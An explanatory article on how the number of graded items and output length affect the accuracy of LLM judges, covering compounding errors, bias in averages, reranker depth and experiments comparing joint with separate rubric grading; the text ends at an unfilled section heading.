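# How set size and output length affect the accuracy of LLM judges

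## What is being graded, and what grows when the set grows?

An LLM judge, sometimes called an autograder or autorater, is a large language model (LLM) that scores, labels or ranks another system's output. Researchers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because string comparison fails when two correct answers use different words. Often the judge has one short answer to check. A long list, table or research report may contain hundreds of separate facts to check, and the judge's accuracy on a single answer may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the whole output.

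*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for search agents, which are language models that run web searches and read pages over many steps. One task asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, concert name, country, city and venue of each. The reference table has 533 rows. Software pairs the agent's rows with the reference rows by date and compares dates, concert names and countries as strings. An LLM judge checks cities and venues, and should accept any value that refers to the same place as the reference. If the agent finds all 533 shows, the judge has 1,066 cells to check.

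### From prompt to verdict

To call a judge, a program assembles a prompt containing the grading instructions, the task given to the graded system, that system's output and often a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria). The model generates text, and the program extracts the verdict from it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) ran a correctness test on ten models in which the judge receives a question, a verified answer and a proposed answer, and returns a single "true" or "false" in a fixed format. A looser template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge reason step by step and then give one whole number from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together.

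Both of these are pointwise judging, in which the judge assesses one output by itself. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists two other forms: pairwise judging, in which the model picks the better of two outputs, and listwise judging, in which it ranks several. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses datasets of all three kinds: single research reports with a human score, pairs of texts with a human preference, and groups of outputs with a human ranking. It presents each pair to the judge in both orders to reduce the position effect, a change in the verdict caused by where the material appears in the prompt.

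The grading format is a poor guide to how much a judge has to check in one call. Grading the concert table is pointwise because there is only one output, but that output contains hundreds of details that can be right or wrong.

### Items, and who counts them

An item is the smallest unit that gets its own verdict: a list entry, a table cell, a claim, a sentence or a rubric criterion. The set size, n, is the number of items to check in one output. It depends partly on which unit the benchmark's designers choose. The concert table, for example, has 533 items if the unit is a row and 2,665 if it is a cell. Set sizes vary widely across published benchmarks. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean benchmark, aims for sets of 8 to 40 members. In WideSearch, a complete answer averages about 940 cells for the English questions and 2,000 for the Chinese ones, and nine of the 200 tasks need more than 5,000.

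In joint grading, which papers often call batched evaluation, one call to the judge returns verdicts on many items. In separate grading, each item gets its own call. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses joint grading. Its judge returns a true or false for every entry on the reference list, then lists any extra answers the agent gave. The search tasks in *AJ-Bench* (2026) include a judge prompt for separate grading, which limits each call to a single table row and instructs the model to ignore completeness. A judge that sees only one row cannot detect that another is missing, so a separate step has to count omissions.

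### Four quantities that rise together

When a list gets longer, four things can change for the judge:

- the number of items, n;
- the length of each item, in tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes);
- the total length of the prompt;
- the number of verdicts the judge must write in one call.

Simple arithmetic links three of them. Suppose the instructions and other fixed text take c tokens, each item takes ℓ tokens, and its reference value takes r. The prompt length is then

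L = c + n(ℓ + r).

If c = 300 and ℓ = r = 10, which are plausible sizes for a column of venue names, judging ten venues takes a prompt of 500 tokens and ten verdicts. Judging all 533 in one joint call takes a prompt of 10,960 tokens and 533 verdicts. Only the length of each item stays the same. If the judge does worse on all 533, the comparison cannot show whether the extra items, the extra text or the extra verdicts lowered its accuracy.

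The number of verdicts is the easiest variable to isolate. An experimenter can give the judge the same 533 pairs and ask whether they all match, instead of asking for a verdict on each. The number of verdicts then falls from 533 to one, and only a few words of instruction in the prompt change. Rubrics allow a similar comparison. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) ran the same judges on whole rubrics and on one criterion at a time, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also compares joint with separate grading of criteria. These comparisons isolate the number of verdicts slightly less well, because a prompt with one criterion leaves out the text of the others.

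An experimenter can also change prompt length alone by adding irrelevant text. Adding items of a fixed length always makes the prompt longer, so to compare 10 items with 100 fairly, the experimenter has to pad the shorter prompt and hold the number of verdicts constant. For this reason, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, treat the number of inputs and the length of the context as separate variables, though the models they test do tasks such as judging the sentiment of many film reviews rather than grading another system's output.

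Output length, the number of tokens in the graded output, is separate from set size. A 200-word chatbot reply checked against 30 criteria is a short output with a large set size, while a 5,000-word essay given one overall score is a long output with a single verdict. Studies of essays and studies of lists may therefore report different results without contradicting each other.

### Measures for a list of ten

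Some measures describe the agent's list and others describe the judge, but they often share the same names and are easy to confuse. Suppose the reference list has 12 entries. An agent returns ten entries, eight correct and two wrong, and a judge accepts seven of the correct ones and one of the wrong ones. To test the judge, researchers compare its verdicts with reference judgements, which they treat as correct and which usually come from human experts.

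| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the list | share of the agent's entries that are correct | 8/10 | 80% |
| Recall of the list | share of the reference entries that the agent found | 8/12 | 67% |
| F1 of the list | harmonic mean of precision and recall | (2 × 0.80 × 0.67)/(0.80 + 0.67) | 73% |
| Per-item accuracy of the judge | share of its verdicts that match the reference judgement | (7 + 1)/10 | 80% |
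| True positive rate of the judge | share of correct entries that it accepts | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| False positive rate of the judge | share of wrong entries that it accepts | 1/2 | 50% |

The per-item error rate, e, is one minus the per-item accuracy, here 20%. This error is not visible in the agent's score. The judge accepted eight entries, so the precision computed from its verdicts is 80%, which matches the true figure because one wrongful rejection and one wrongful acceptance cancelled out. A benchmark can therefore report a correct average from a judge that is wrong on one entry in five, but that average doesn't help a user who wants to know which entries to trust.

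Precision and recall can also measure how well the judge finds errors. It rejected two entries, one of which was wrong, so its precision is 50%. It caught one of the two real errors, so its recall is also 50%, and so is its F1.

A set-level verdict is one judgement on the whole set, such as "every entry is correct". A program can derive it from the item verdicts, or the judge can give it directly. For the list above, the derived verdict is "no" because the judge rejected two entries, and "no" is right. If a second list has ten correct entries and the judge rejects one, the judge's per-item accuracy rises to 90%, but the set-level verdict is wrong. Across both lists, the judge gets 17 of 20 items right (85%) and one of two set-level verdicts right (50%). A single false rejection fails a perfect list, so set-level verdicts on such lists are more likely to be wrong as n grows, even if e stays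 the same.

Benchmarks usually report both F1 and a strict measure of whether the whole set is correct. Gupta and colleagues count an answer as fully correct only if it contains every reference entry and nothing else. The best agent in their test, Gemini Deep Research Agent, had an average F1 of 81.9% and gave fully correct answers 66.1% of the time. Both figures measure the agent's performance, as graded by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

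### How accurate is a single verdict?

Judges' accuracy with one item and one verdict is the baseline for any claim that they get worse on large sets. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured this baseline in October 2026. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, then judged each answer against the verified one. Each model was tested with each of three prompts at two levels of reasoning effort, which gave 60 judge designs.

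Average accuracy was 96.5%, and individual designs ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. On 47 ambiguous items, the average fell to 64.4%. GLM-5.3, a typical model in the group, scored 96.7% overall and 62.3% on the ambiguous items. The other models scored between 34% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) and 81% (gpt-oss 120b) on those items, which made up 8% of the test but accounted for 79% of all errors. In about two thirds of the errors, the judge accepted a wrong answer. That share was 81% with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest.

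The headline figure is less reliable than it looks because most of the labels come from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed on an item, the majority verdict became the correct label. This rule determined the labels for 553 of the 600 items, and people resolved the other 47. The designs were unanimous on 429 items, so they were all counted as correct on those. The rule alone guarantees an average accuracy of nearly 98% on the 553 items, and a mistake shared by all ten models would count as a correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that the partly consensus-based labels weaken their accuracy findings.

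Judges could be making the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities and no text. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong by the human labels, 96% of the LLM verdicts matched its answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if errors were independent. Their tasks were mostly ratings on ordered scales, which leave more room for a shared bias than matching an answer to a reference, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The result is still a good reason to treat 96.5% as closer to a rate of agreement than a rate of correctness.

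Baseline accuracy is much lower when the task is harder and judges are scored against human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested three cheaper 2026 models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on yes-or-no rubric criteria, one criterion per call. The judges matched the human label 76% to 79% of the time on students' chemistry answers and 70% to 80% of the time on chatbots' replies to health questions. Some of the disagreements may be due to errors in the labels. The task is also less mechanical than comparing an answer with a verified one, because the judge must decide whether a free-form text satisfies a criterion.

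Checking a concert venue against a reference table is like the easier of these tasks, and grading a research report against a rubric is like the harder one. LLM judges have no single normal accuracy. To show that a larger set lowers accuracy, a study has to test the same judge on the same items and labels at different set sizes.

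## How much of the loss comes from arithmetic alone?

A judge that is equally accurate on every item can still give worse results on a larger set. Some of the loss comes from the number of verdicts, and some from the mix of correct and incorrect items. Both would affect a human grader or a medical test with the same error rates.

### Getting every verdict right

Suppose the judge is wrong on any one item with probability e, and a mistake on one item doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. It gets one item right with probability 1 − e, two with probability (1 − e)², and all n with probability

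(1 − e)^n.

At e = 3.5%, the average error rate in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's single-answer test, the judge grades about 49% of 20-item lists and about 3% of 100-item lists without a mistake. It makes n × e wrong verdicts on average, which is 0.7 for 20 items, 3.5 for 100 and about 37 for the 1,066 city and venue cells in the concert table. To grade 100 items without a mistake 95% of the time, the judge would need an error rate of about 0.05%, or one wrong verdict in 2,000.

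For set-level verdicts, suppose a program passes a list only when the judge accepts every entry. A list of n correct entries then passes with probability TPR^n, where TPR is the judge's true positive rate. With a TPR of 95%, that is 36% for 20 entries and 0.6% for 100. If one of the n entries is wrong, the list passes with probability FPR × TPR^(n−1), where FPR is the judge's false positive rate. With an FPR of 20%, that is 7.5% for 20 entries and 0.1% for 100.

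As a flawed list grows, the judge is therefore more likely to correctly fail it, but often because it mistakenly rejected a correct entry. At 100 entries nearly every list fails, so the verdict hardly separates perfect lists from flawed ones. A benchmark that counts fully correct answers this way will undercount them most on tasks with long answers.

### When errors cluster

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, explicitly state the independence assumption in their statistical model of LLM judges. The assumption is reasonable for unrelated answers in separate calls, but harder to defend for 533 venues from one agent, because a single unclear rule, such as whether a stadium's former name counts, could cause the same mistake in dozens of rows.

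Clustering leaves the average number of errors unchanged but puts more of them in the same lists, so more lists have no errors. Suppose the judge's error rate is 1% on nine lists in ten and 26% on the tenth, which is full of ambiguous items. The average is still 3.5%, but the judge now grades about 74% of 20-item lists and 33% of 100-item lists without a mistake. Real lists may well differ in this way, since a few ambiguous items caused most of the errors in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test.

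In the extreme case, the judge gets each list either entirely right or entirely wrong, and 96.5% of lists are error-free at any length. Errors can also be spread more evenly than chance would spread them. If no 20-item list had more than one error, only 30% of the lists would be error-free.

*GOLD PANNING* (2025) describes one way that verdicts from a single call could become negatively correlated. The paper presents a method for finding relevant documents by reshuffling their order in the prompt. Error rates at each position were estimated by hiding one relevant document among distractors and recording which documents the model cited. The paper's calculations assume that the citations are independent, but a model with a "citation budget" would be less likely to cite one document after citing another. A judge that tends to report only a few errors per list might behave the same way.

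### Average scores

Many benchmarks report an average, such as the share of entries that are correct. Let p be the true share. The judge accepts correct items at its true positive rate and incorrect items at its false positive rate, so the expected measured share is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this relationship to LLM judges. It traces the estimator that reverses the relationship to Rogan and Gladen (1978), who worked on estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

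If p = 0.9, the TPR is 0.95 and the FPR is 0.20, the judge accepts 85.5% of all items correctly and another 2% wrongly. The measured share is therefore 0.875, which is 2.5 percentage points too low. This bias is the same for 20 items as for 20,000. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the average, is √(0.875 × 0.125 / n), so it shrinks as the number of items n grows.

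| Set size | Chance that all verdicts are right | Standard error of the measured share | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 7.4 points | −2.5 points |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3.3 points | −2.5 points |
| 175 | below 0.001% | 2.5 points | −2.5 points |
| 1,000 | effectively zero | 1.0 point | −2.5 points |

The bias exceeds the standard error once there are more than about 175 items. Adding items beyond that makes the score more precise but no closer to the truth. This calculation treats the items as a random sample from a larger pool. If the aim is only to find what share of one list is correct, the judge's mistakes are the only source of noise, and the bias exceeds the standard error at about 94 items.

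When errors cluster within a list, noise falls more slowly as the list gets longer. If the verdicts on any two items in a list have a correlation of 0.05, then 100 verdicts give as much information as about 17 independent ones, and no list, however long, can give more than 20 would. The standard error for a single list would therefore never fall below 7.4 points. Averaging over many lists would remove that noise but not the bias.

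The bias also depends on what share of the list is correct. The same judge gives exactly the right score when 80% of the items are correct, because its two kinds of error cancel out. At 50% it gives 57.5%, which is 7.5 points too high. Shen and colleagues write the formula for failures instead of correct answers, with the measured failure rate equal to FPR + (TPR − FPR) × the true failure rate. The measured difference between two systems is therefore the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, here 0.75. If one agent's share of correct entries is 10 points higher than another's, the measured gap is 7.5 points.

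The mix of correct and incorrect items also changes the judge's per-item accuracy. With these rates, the judge is wrong on 6.5% of items when 90% of them are correct, and on 12.5% when half are. If an agent's longer lists contain more wrong entries, a study that reports only overall accuracy would show the judge getting worse with set size, even if the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect items stayed the same. To rule this out, the study has to report the true and false positive rates separately or keep the mix constant.

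A judge that misses most failures can severely distort an average. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling live transactions, and estimated that it caught 18% to 22% of failure patterns. If a judge catches 20% of failures, never flags a good conversation, and flags 10% of all conversations, then 50% of all conversations failed. In the paper's main batch the judge flagged nothing. Without human labels, a result of zero puts no upper limit on the true failure rate, however large the batch is.

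*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that when both error rates are known, the formula can be reversed to remove the bias. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the judge barely separates correct from incorrect items.

### When correct items are rare

Sometimes the judge acts as a filter, and the user keeps only what it accepts. If k of the n candidates are correct, the expected makeup of the accepted list gives a precision of roughly

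k × TPR / (k × TPR + (n − k) × FPR).

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.02. With 10 correct items among 20, it accepts on average 9.5 correct items and 0.2 wrong ones, so 98% of the accepted items are correct. With 10 correct items among 1,000, it still accepts 9.5 correct items on average, but it also accepts 19.8 of the 990 wrong ones, so only about 32% of the accepted items are correct. To get back to 98%, the judge would need an FPR of about 0.0002, a hundred times lower.

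Per-item accuracy does not show this. It rises from 96.5% to 98% because most of the added items are wrong, and the judge is better at rejecting wrong items than at accepting correct ones.

Rare errors cause the same problem in reverse. If 990 of 1,000 entries are correct, this judge rejects, on average, 9.8 of the 10 wrong entries and 49.5 of the correct ones. Only 17% of the entries it rejects are wrong, so a person checking them would read about six for every error found.

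A larger set lowers the accuracy of the accepted list only if the share of correct entries falls. If half the entries are correct at every set size, the accepted list stays 98% correct. The 1,000-item example applies to an agent that returns hundreds of guesses to a question with ten right answers, but not to a long concert table that is mostly correct.

### Matching one list against another

When a judge compares two long lists, few of the possible pairs are correct matches. Checking n returned entries against m reference entries gives n × m possible pairs, but if each entry has at most one counterpart, the number of true matches can't exceed the length of the shorter list. Two identical lists of 10 entries produce 100 pairs, of which 90 are not matches, and increasing the length to 100 produces 10,000 pairs, of which 9,900 are not matches. If the judge wrongly matches 1% of non-matching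 pairs, the expected number of false matches rises from 0.9 to 99.

Each additional reference entry is another chance for the judge to accept a wrong entry. With the same 1% rate and independent errors, a wrong entry has at least one false match 9.6% of the time against 10 reference entries and 63% of the time against 100. The false positive rate per entry rises more than sixfold, although the judge is no worse at comparing any given pair.

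Allowing each reference entry to be used only once limits false matches, but a false match can still take the place of a true one. In WideSearch, Wong and colleagues avoid most of this problem by having software pair the rows before the judge compares them. For the concert table, the judge compares at most 533 pairs of venues instead of all 284,089 possible pairs. A judge that sees both lists in one call may not explicitly compare every pair, but it has as many chances to make a false match as if it did.

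Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured how much false matches can matter in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They split human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals into single criticisms to find out how often two reviewers raised the same point. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms. On 164 pairs with labels derived from expert annotations, it recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs (61 of 70) and 96.8% of the non-matching ones (91 of 94).

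The judge wrongly labels 3.2% of non-matching pairs as matches. Two reviews with nine criticisms each give 81 pairs, so even if the reviewers agreed on nothing, the judge would report between two and three matches on average. Across 19,901 pairs from different human reviewers, it labelled about 6.0% as matches. After correcting for the judge's error rates, Kim and colleagues estimated that the true share was 3.4%, so about half of the reported matches between human reviewers were probably false. For pairs from different AI reviewers, where real matches were much more common, the correction hardly changed the share, which stayed near 21%.

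The corrected human figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 7.7%. The judge's false-match rate comes from only three mistakes on 94 non-matching pairs, and the labelled set contained no pairs of human criticisms. When true matches are this rare, the corrected figure depends most on the false-match rate, and 94 pairs are too few to estimate that rate precisely.

### Rerankers and longer candidate lists

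Search systems show the same kind of problem when they score documents one at a time. A first-stage search quickly retrieves a set of candidates, and a second model, called a reranker, scores and reorders them. Many rerankers are cross-encoders, which read the query together with one document, so a document's score is the same whether there are ten other candidates or a thousand. This is close to separate grading, although the reranker judges relevance instead of correctness.

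In *Drowning in Documents*, Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) tested the then-common assumption that a reranker improves on a less compute-intensive first-stage search. They used strong first-stage search and increasingly large candidate sets. The best rerankers available at the time improved the results at first, but the benefit gradually declined as they scored more documents, and past a certain point reranking could make the results worse.

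Models that read one document at a time probably decline on larger candidate sets because each extra irrelevant document is another chance for a mistakenly high score. Long prompts can't explain the decline in these models. If each irrelevant document independently has a 1% chance of outscoring the one relevant document, the relevant document stays on top 91% of the time among 10 candidates and 37% of the time among 100. A larger candidate set can also bring in relevant documents that the first search ranked too low, which would explain why results improve before they decline.

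Later tests disagree about whether the decline shows up at ordinary depths, where depth is the number of candidates the reranker scores. In *BRIGHT+* (2025), the small reranker MiniLM made little difference with 10 candidates and hurt the results with 100. *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth* (Huo, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested depths up to 1,000 on 1,000 web search queries. For many queries, results levelled off or got worse beyond a best depth. With a strong first-stage search, SPLADE, and the reranker Mono-T5, the best depth averaged about 20. Choosing the best depth for each query improved results by more than 7% over always reranking 1,000. That gain is probably too high, because the paper used the same relevance labels to choose each depth and to score it. The labels also came from an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini.

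Two other studies found that deeper reranking helped. Both used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, and tested depths of 10, 20 and 50. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026), in *Rerank Before You Reason*, used the small cross-encoder Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B to choose documents for a search agent. When the agent was gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, answer accuracy rose from 41.4% without reranking to 46.4%, 48.4% and 52.9% at the three depths. Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, tested three rerankers that score each passage alone, and accuracy mostly rose with depth. With Mono-T5 reranking results from BM25, a keyword search method, accuracy rose from 57.2% without reranking to 63.1%, 67.4% and 68.9%.

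These findings are compatible with those of Huo and colleagues. Neither BrowseComp-Plus study went past 50 candidates, and the questions were hard enough that the first search often ranked useful documents low. In Sharifymoghaddam and Lin's test on the original questions, the top five results contained only 15% of the relevant documents on average, so there was a lot to gain by looking further down the list. When the first search already puts the right documents near the top, a deeper list mostly adds chances for error.

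Newer rerankers may also make fewer of these errors. In *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026) gave Qwen3-Reranker-8B 100 candidates per query. The model improved on the BM25 ranking in nine of ten test collections and was slightly worse in the other. They didn't vary the number of candidates, so it's unclear whether fewer would have been better still.

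When a reranker reads all the candidates in one prompt, arithmetic is no longer the only possible explanation for a decline. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) tested one such reranker, RubricRanker, on 10 to 50 documents. The benefits levelled off or fell after about 30 documents on one benchmark and 40 on another. The paper suggests that the long input may have made the reranker less accurate, but the test doesn't separate that effect from the extra chances for error.

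## Do judges err more per item when they grade many items in one call?

To test whether a judge makes more errors per item in a joint call, an experimenter can have it grade the same items once in separate calls and once together, and compare both sets of verdicts with the same labels. Using the same items keeps the mix of correct and incorrect ones constant.

Experiments on grading several items in one call have had mixed results. Joint grading made one small judge less accurate, and batches of 90 made three 2024 models much less accurate. Grading two to ten criteria per call made little difference on average for low-priced judges from 2026.

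### Rubric criteria in one call

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested this in September 2026 with two open models as judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B. They graded answers to medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, had written the answers during their training. Combining the two judges, two answer-writing models and two subjects gave eight settings. In separate grading, the judge received the question, the answer and one criterion, and returned a short explanation followed by "true" or "false". In joint grading, it received a numbered list of all the criteria and returned an explanation and a verdict for each.

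Joint grading lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings. The smaller judge became more permissive, accepting more of the criteria that the answer met but also more of those that it didn't. Its share of "true" verdicts rose at every position in the rubric, but much more in the early and middle parts than near the end. GPT-OSS-20B changed far less on all of these measures.

The shift toward permissiveness probably lowered accuracy more in this test than it would have on stronger answers. A judge that accepts too readily makes most of its mistakes on unmet criteria, and the answers in this test left many criteria unmet. After training with these judges, the two answer-writing models earned only about 24% to 52% of the available rubric points on held-out questions in the two subjects.

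The prompts also differed in their examples, not just in the number of criteria. The separate-grading prompt contained three worked examples, two of them on criteria that describe undesirable behaviour, such as "is overly verbose". The joint prompt covered such criteria with a single short example. A model with 3 billion parameters may depend on these examples, so some of its lost accuracy could come from the shorter guidance.

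### Are the reference labels good enough?

The reference labels for the criteria in that study were the majority vote of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with no human labelling. GPT-OSS-120B belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B and may share its mistakes. If the three models graded one criterion at a time, their labels could also favour separate grading, because mistakes that models tend to make in that format would count as correct.

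Some of the evidence doesn't depend on these labels. The rise in "true" verdicts and its link to position come from comparing the judge's own verdicts on the same answers. The study also repeated each judgement five times, and joint grading made the repeated verdicts less consistent in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge's verdicts therefore changed systematically and became less stable, but the claim that the changes were for the worse depends on the model vote.

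The study mainly examined verdicts as training rewards, and joint grading had another drawback there because it produced more tied scores. The training method samples eight answers to each question and learns from the differences in their scores, so it learns nothing when all eight tie. With the smaller judge on science questions, the share of answer pairs with tied scores rose under joint grading from 32.5% to 57.0% for one answer-writing model and from 26.3% to 63.6% for the other. Ties rose by only about three percentage points on medical questions, and by at most seven with GPT-OSS-20B. A separate copy of the model was trained with each grading format, so the two formats did not score identical answers. After training, the models rewarded by joint grading had the higher average score in only six of 16 comparisons.

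### The same test with human labels

Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two formats using human labels and more recent judges. The three 2026 models from their single-criterion test (Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek for short) graded 1,021 outputs from nine datasets, first one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric in one call. The criteria had the same wording and answer options in both formats. The datasets averaged between two and ten criteria per output.

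Across the 27 combinations of judge and dataset, joint grading was more accurate in 13, less accurate in 11 and equally accurate in three. On the chemistry answers and health replies, the two datasets with only yes-or-no criteria, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.9 percentage points to a gain of 2.2. These two datasets most closely match the task in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, but they show no sign of the general loss of accuracy reported there.

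The largest changes were on ordered scales. Luna and Gemini each gained about six points on essays by English learners, and only these two changes stayed significant in the main test after correction for 27 comparisons. Luna lost 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions, and Gemini lost 4.5 on an assistant's replies. Without the essays, the pooled change was −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, and all three 95% confidence intervals included zero. The intervals also included losses of up to about two points.

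The gains on essays are weak evidence for joint grading. Luna matched the human score on only 14% of essay ratings with separate calls and 20% with a joint call. Luna and Gemini both graded the essays too harshly, and joint grading made them more lenient. That shift makes a harsh judge more accurate but a lenient one less accurate, so it could explain both the gain here and the small Qwen judge's loss. DeepSeek, however, became slightly harsher on the essays. Luna's gain was also uneven, with accuracy rising from 13% to 31% on syntax but falling from 45% to 33% on cohesion.

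Although average accuracy held steady, switching formats changed 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 11.6% of Gemini's and 22.6% of DeepSeek's. Some of these changes reflect ordinary inconsistency. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated identical joint requests for about a tenth of the outputs, 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of the verdicts changed, respectively. On those same outputs, switching formats changed between 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points more verdicts than repeating the joint request did. Joint grading therefore affects individual verdicts, but for these judges it corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong.

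The judges also reasoned less about each criterion in a joint call. Total reasoning text fell by about half for Luna and by a third for the other two, without a matching fall in accuracy. However, a failed joint call lost more verdicts than a failed separate call. DeepSeek lost 24 verdicts in five failed joint calls and nine in nine failed separate calls.

Two features of the experiment limit the conclusion. The joint runs took place eight days after the separate ones, under model names that don't identify a fixed version, so an unannounced update could have raised or lowered the results. The outputs were also short, with a maximum of 1,114 words on the seven datasets that used ordered scales.

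Grading several criteria in one call may reduce accuracy more when the output is long. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of coding agents' work averaging 49,400. Human annotators labelled all 2,458 pairs of output and criterion, and two independent groups agreed on 90.4% of them. With one criterion per call, the highest balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on met and unmet criteria) was 94.7% on reports, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 89.4% on coding records, by GPT-5.4. Putting several criteria in one call saved computation but reduced accuracy.

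Record length may explain why this result differs from Rao and Callison-Burch's. The evidence for one coding criterion may be scattered across dozens of tool calls, and a judge grading several criteria in one call has to find the evidence for all of them. The two studies also used different models and criteria, so the comparison doesn't prove that length is the cause. If it is, grading criteria together is riskiest on long records, where it also saves the most processing. Checking ten criteria separately against a 49,400-token record means processing the record ten times.

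### When splitting the rubric made grading worse

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found several cases where splitting a rubric into parts didn't help, which suggests that joint grading isn't always harmful. The report, written for the research organisation RAND, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini). It measured the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, where 0 means perfect agreement, and rescaled it so that tasks with different scales can be compared.

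Criteria decomposition, which breaks a rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, had a larger error than the original rubric in all ten comparisons. For GPT-4.1, the error rose from 0.134 to 0.136 on school essays and from 0.098 to 0.235 on a test of whether chatbots had carried out harmful requests. This is weak evidence about joint grading, because the method changed much besides the number of calls. Another model, o4-mini, rewrote the rubric, and an algorithm then set the weight of each part using 85 artificial examples. The added error could come from the new wording or from weights that fit the artificial examples better than the real ones.

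A second method, list-of-items, is a closer test. It kept the rubric's own items, scored each one 0 or 1 in a separate call, and added up the scores. On 48 biology questions with 1 to 22 items each, the error fell for the three smaller models, from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 0.175 to 0.148 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.152 to 0.136 for GPT-4.1 mini. It rose slightly for the two larger models, from 0.120 to 0.144 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.131 to 0.146 for GPT-4o. With so few questions, all of these differences could be due to chance, though only barely for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

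Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models may struggle to handle several criteria in one prompt, which would fit the results for the small Qwen judge. But the results of a second biology task don't fit a simple rule based on model size. The judges scored records of AI agents trying to order DNA sequences, and separate calls increased the error for all five models, including from 0.038 to 0.086 for GPT-4.1.

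Neither task measures the error rate per item. The judge using the whole rubric returned only a total score, and opposite mistakes can cancel out in a total. The results show that separate calls aren't always better when the user only needs a total.

### Raising the batch size in steps

Comparing one criterion with a whole rubric tests only two set sizes, and few experiments raise the number of items in steps. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025) did so for search results. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon Nova Pro scored passages from 0 to 3 for how well they answered a query. The queries and passages came from a private legal collection and two public ones, one covering web search and the other COVID-19 research.

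For each query, the judges scored the same 90 passages in calls of 1, 30 or 90, so the mix of relevant and irrelevant passages stayed constant. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which shows how well the scores rank relevant passages above irrelevant ones, with 100 being perfect. The table shows averages across the three collections, with one score per passage and the passages in their original order.

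| Passages per call | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.0 | 33.3 | 34.0 |
| 30 | 38.0 | 29.3 | 35.7 |
| 90 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 27.0 |

With 30 passages per call instead of one, results got worse for five of the nine combinations of model and collection, improved for three and stayed the same for one. Claude 3 Sonnet got worse on all three collections. With 90 passages per call, all nine combinations did worse than with one, and their average fell from 35.4 to 27.3.

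A second test, with 30 passages per query, found almost no effect. The nine-way average was 42.3 with one passage per call, 41.3 with ten and 42.1 with 30. The two tests suggest that these models could handle a few dozen passages at once but not 90. They don't show where between 30 and 90 the decline began, or whether it was gradual.

Towards the end of a batch of 90, the models gave relevant and irrelevant passages nearly the same scores. In batches of 30, they separated the two fairly consistently throughout. The average error rate for a long joint call can therefore hide a large difference between early scores, which are reasonably accurate, and late scores, which are nearly uninformative.

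The cause could be the number of passages or the amount of text, since both grew together. The longest batch contained about 24,000 words. All three models date from 2024, so 90 passages shouldn't be treated as a limit for current judges. Single joint calls were weak, but the best batched methods beat separate grading when Korikov and colleagues scored every passage 15 times and averaged the results.

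### How earlier items change later verdicts

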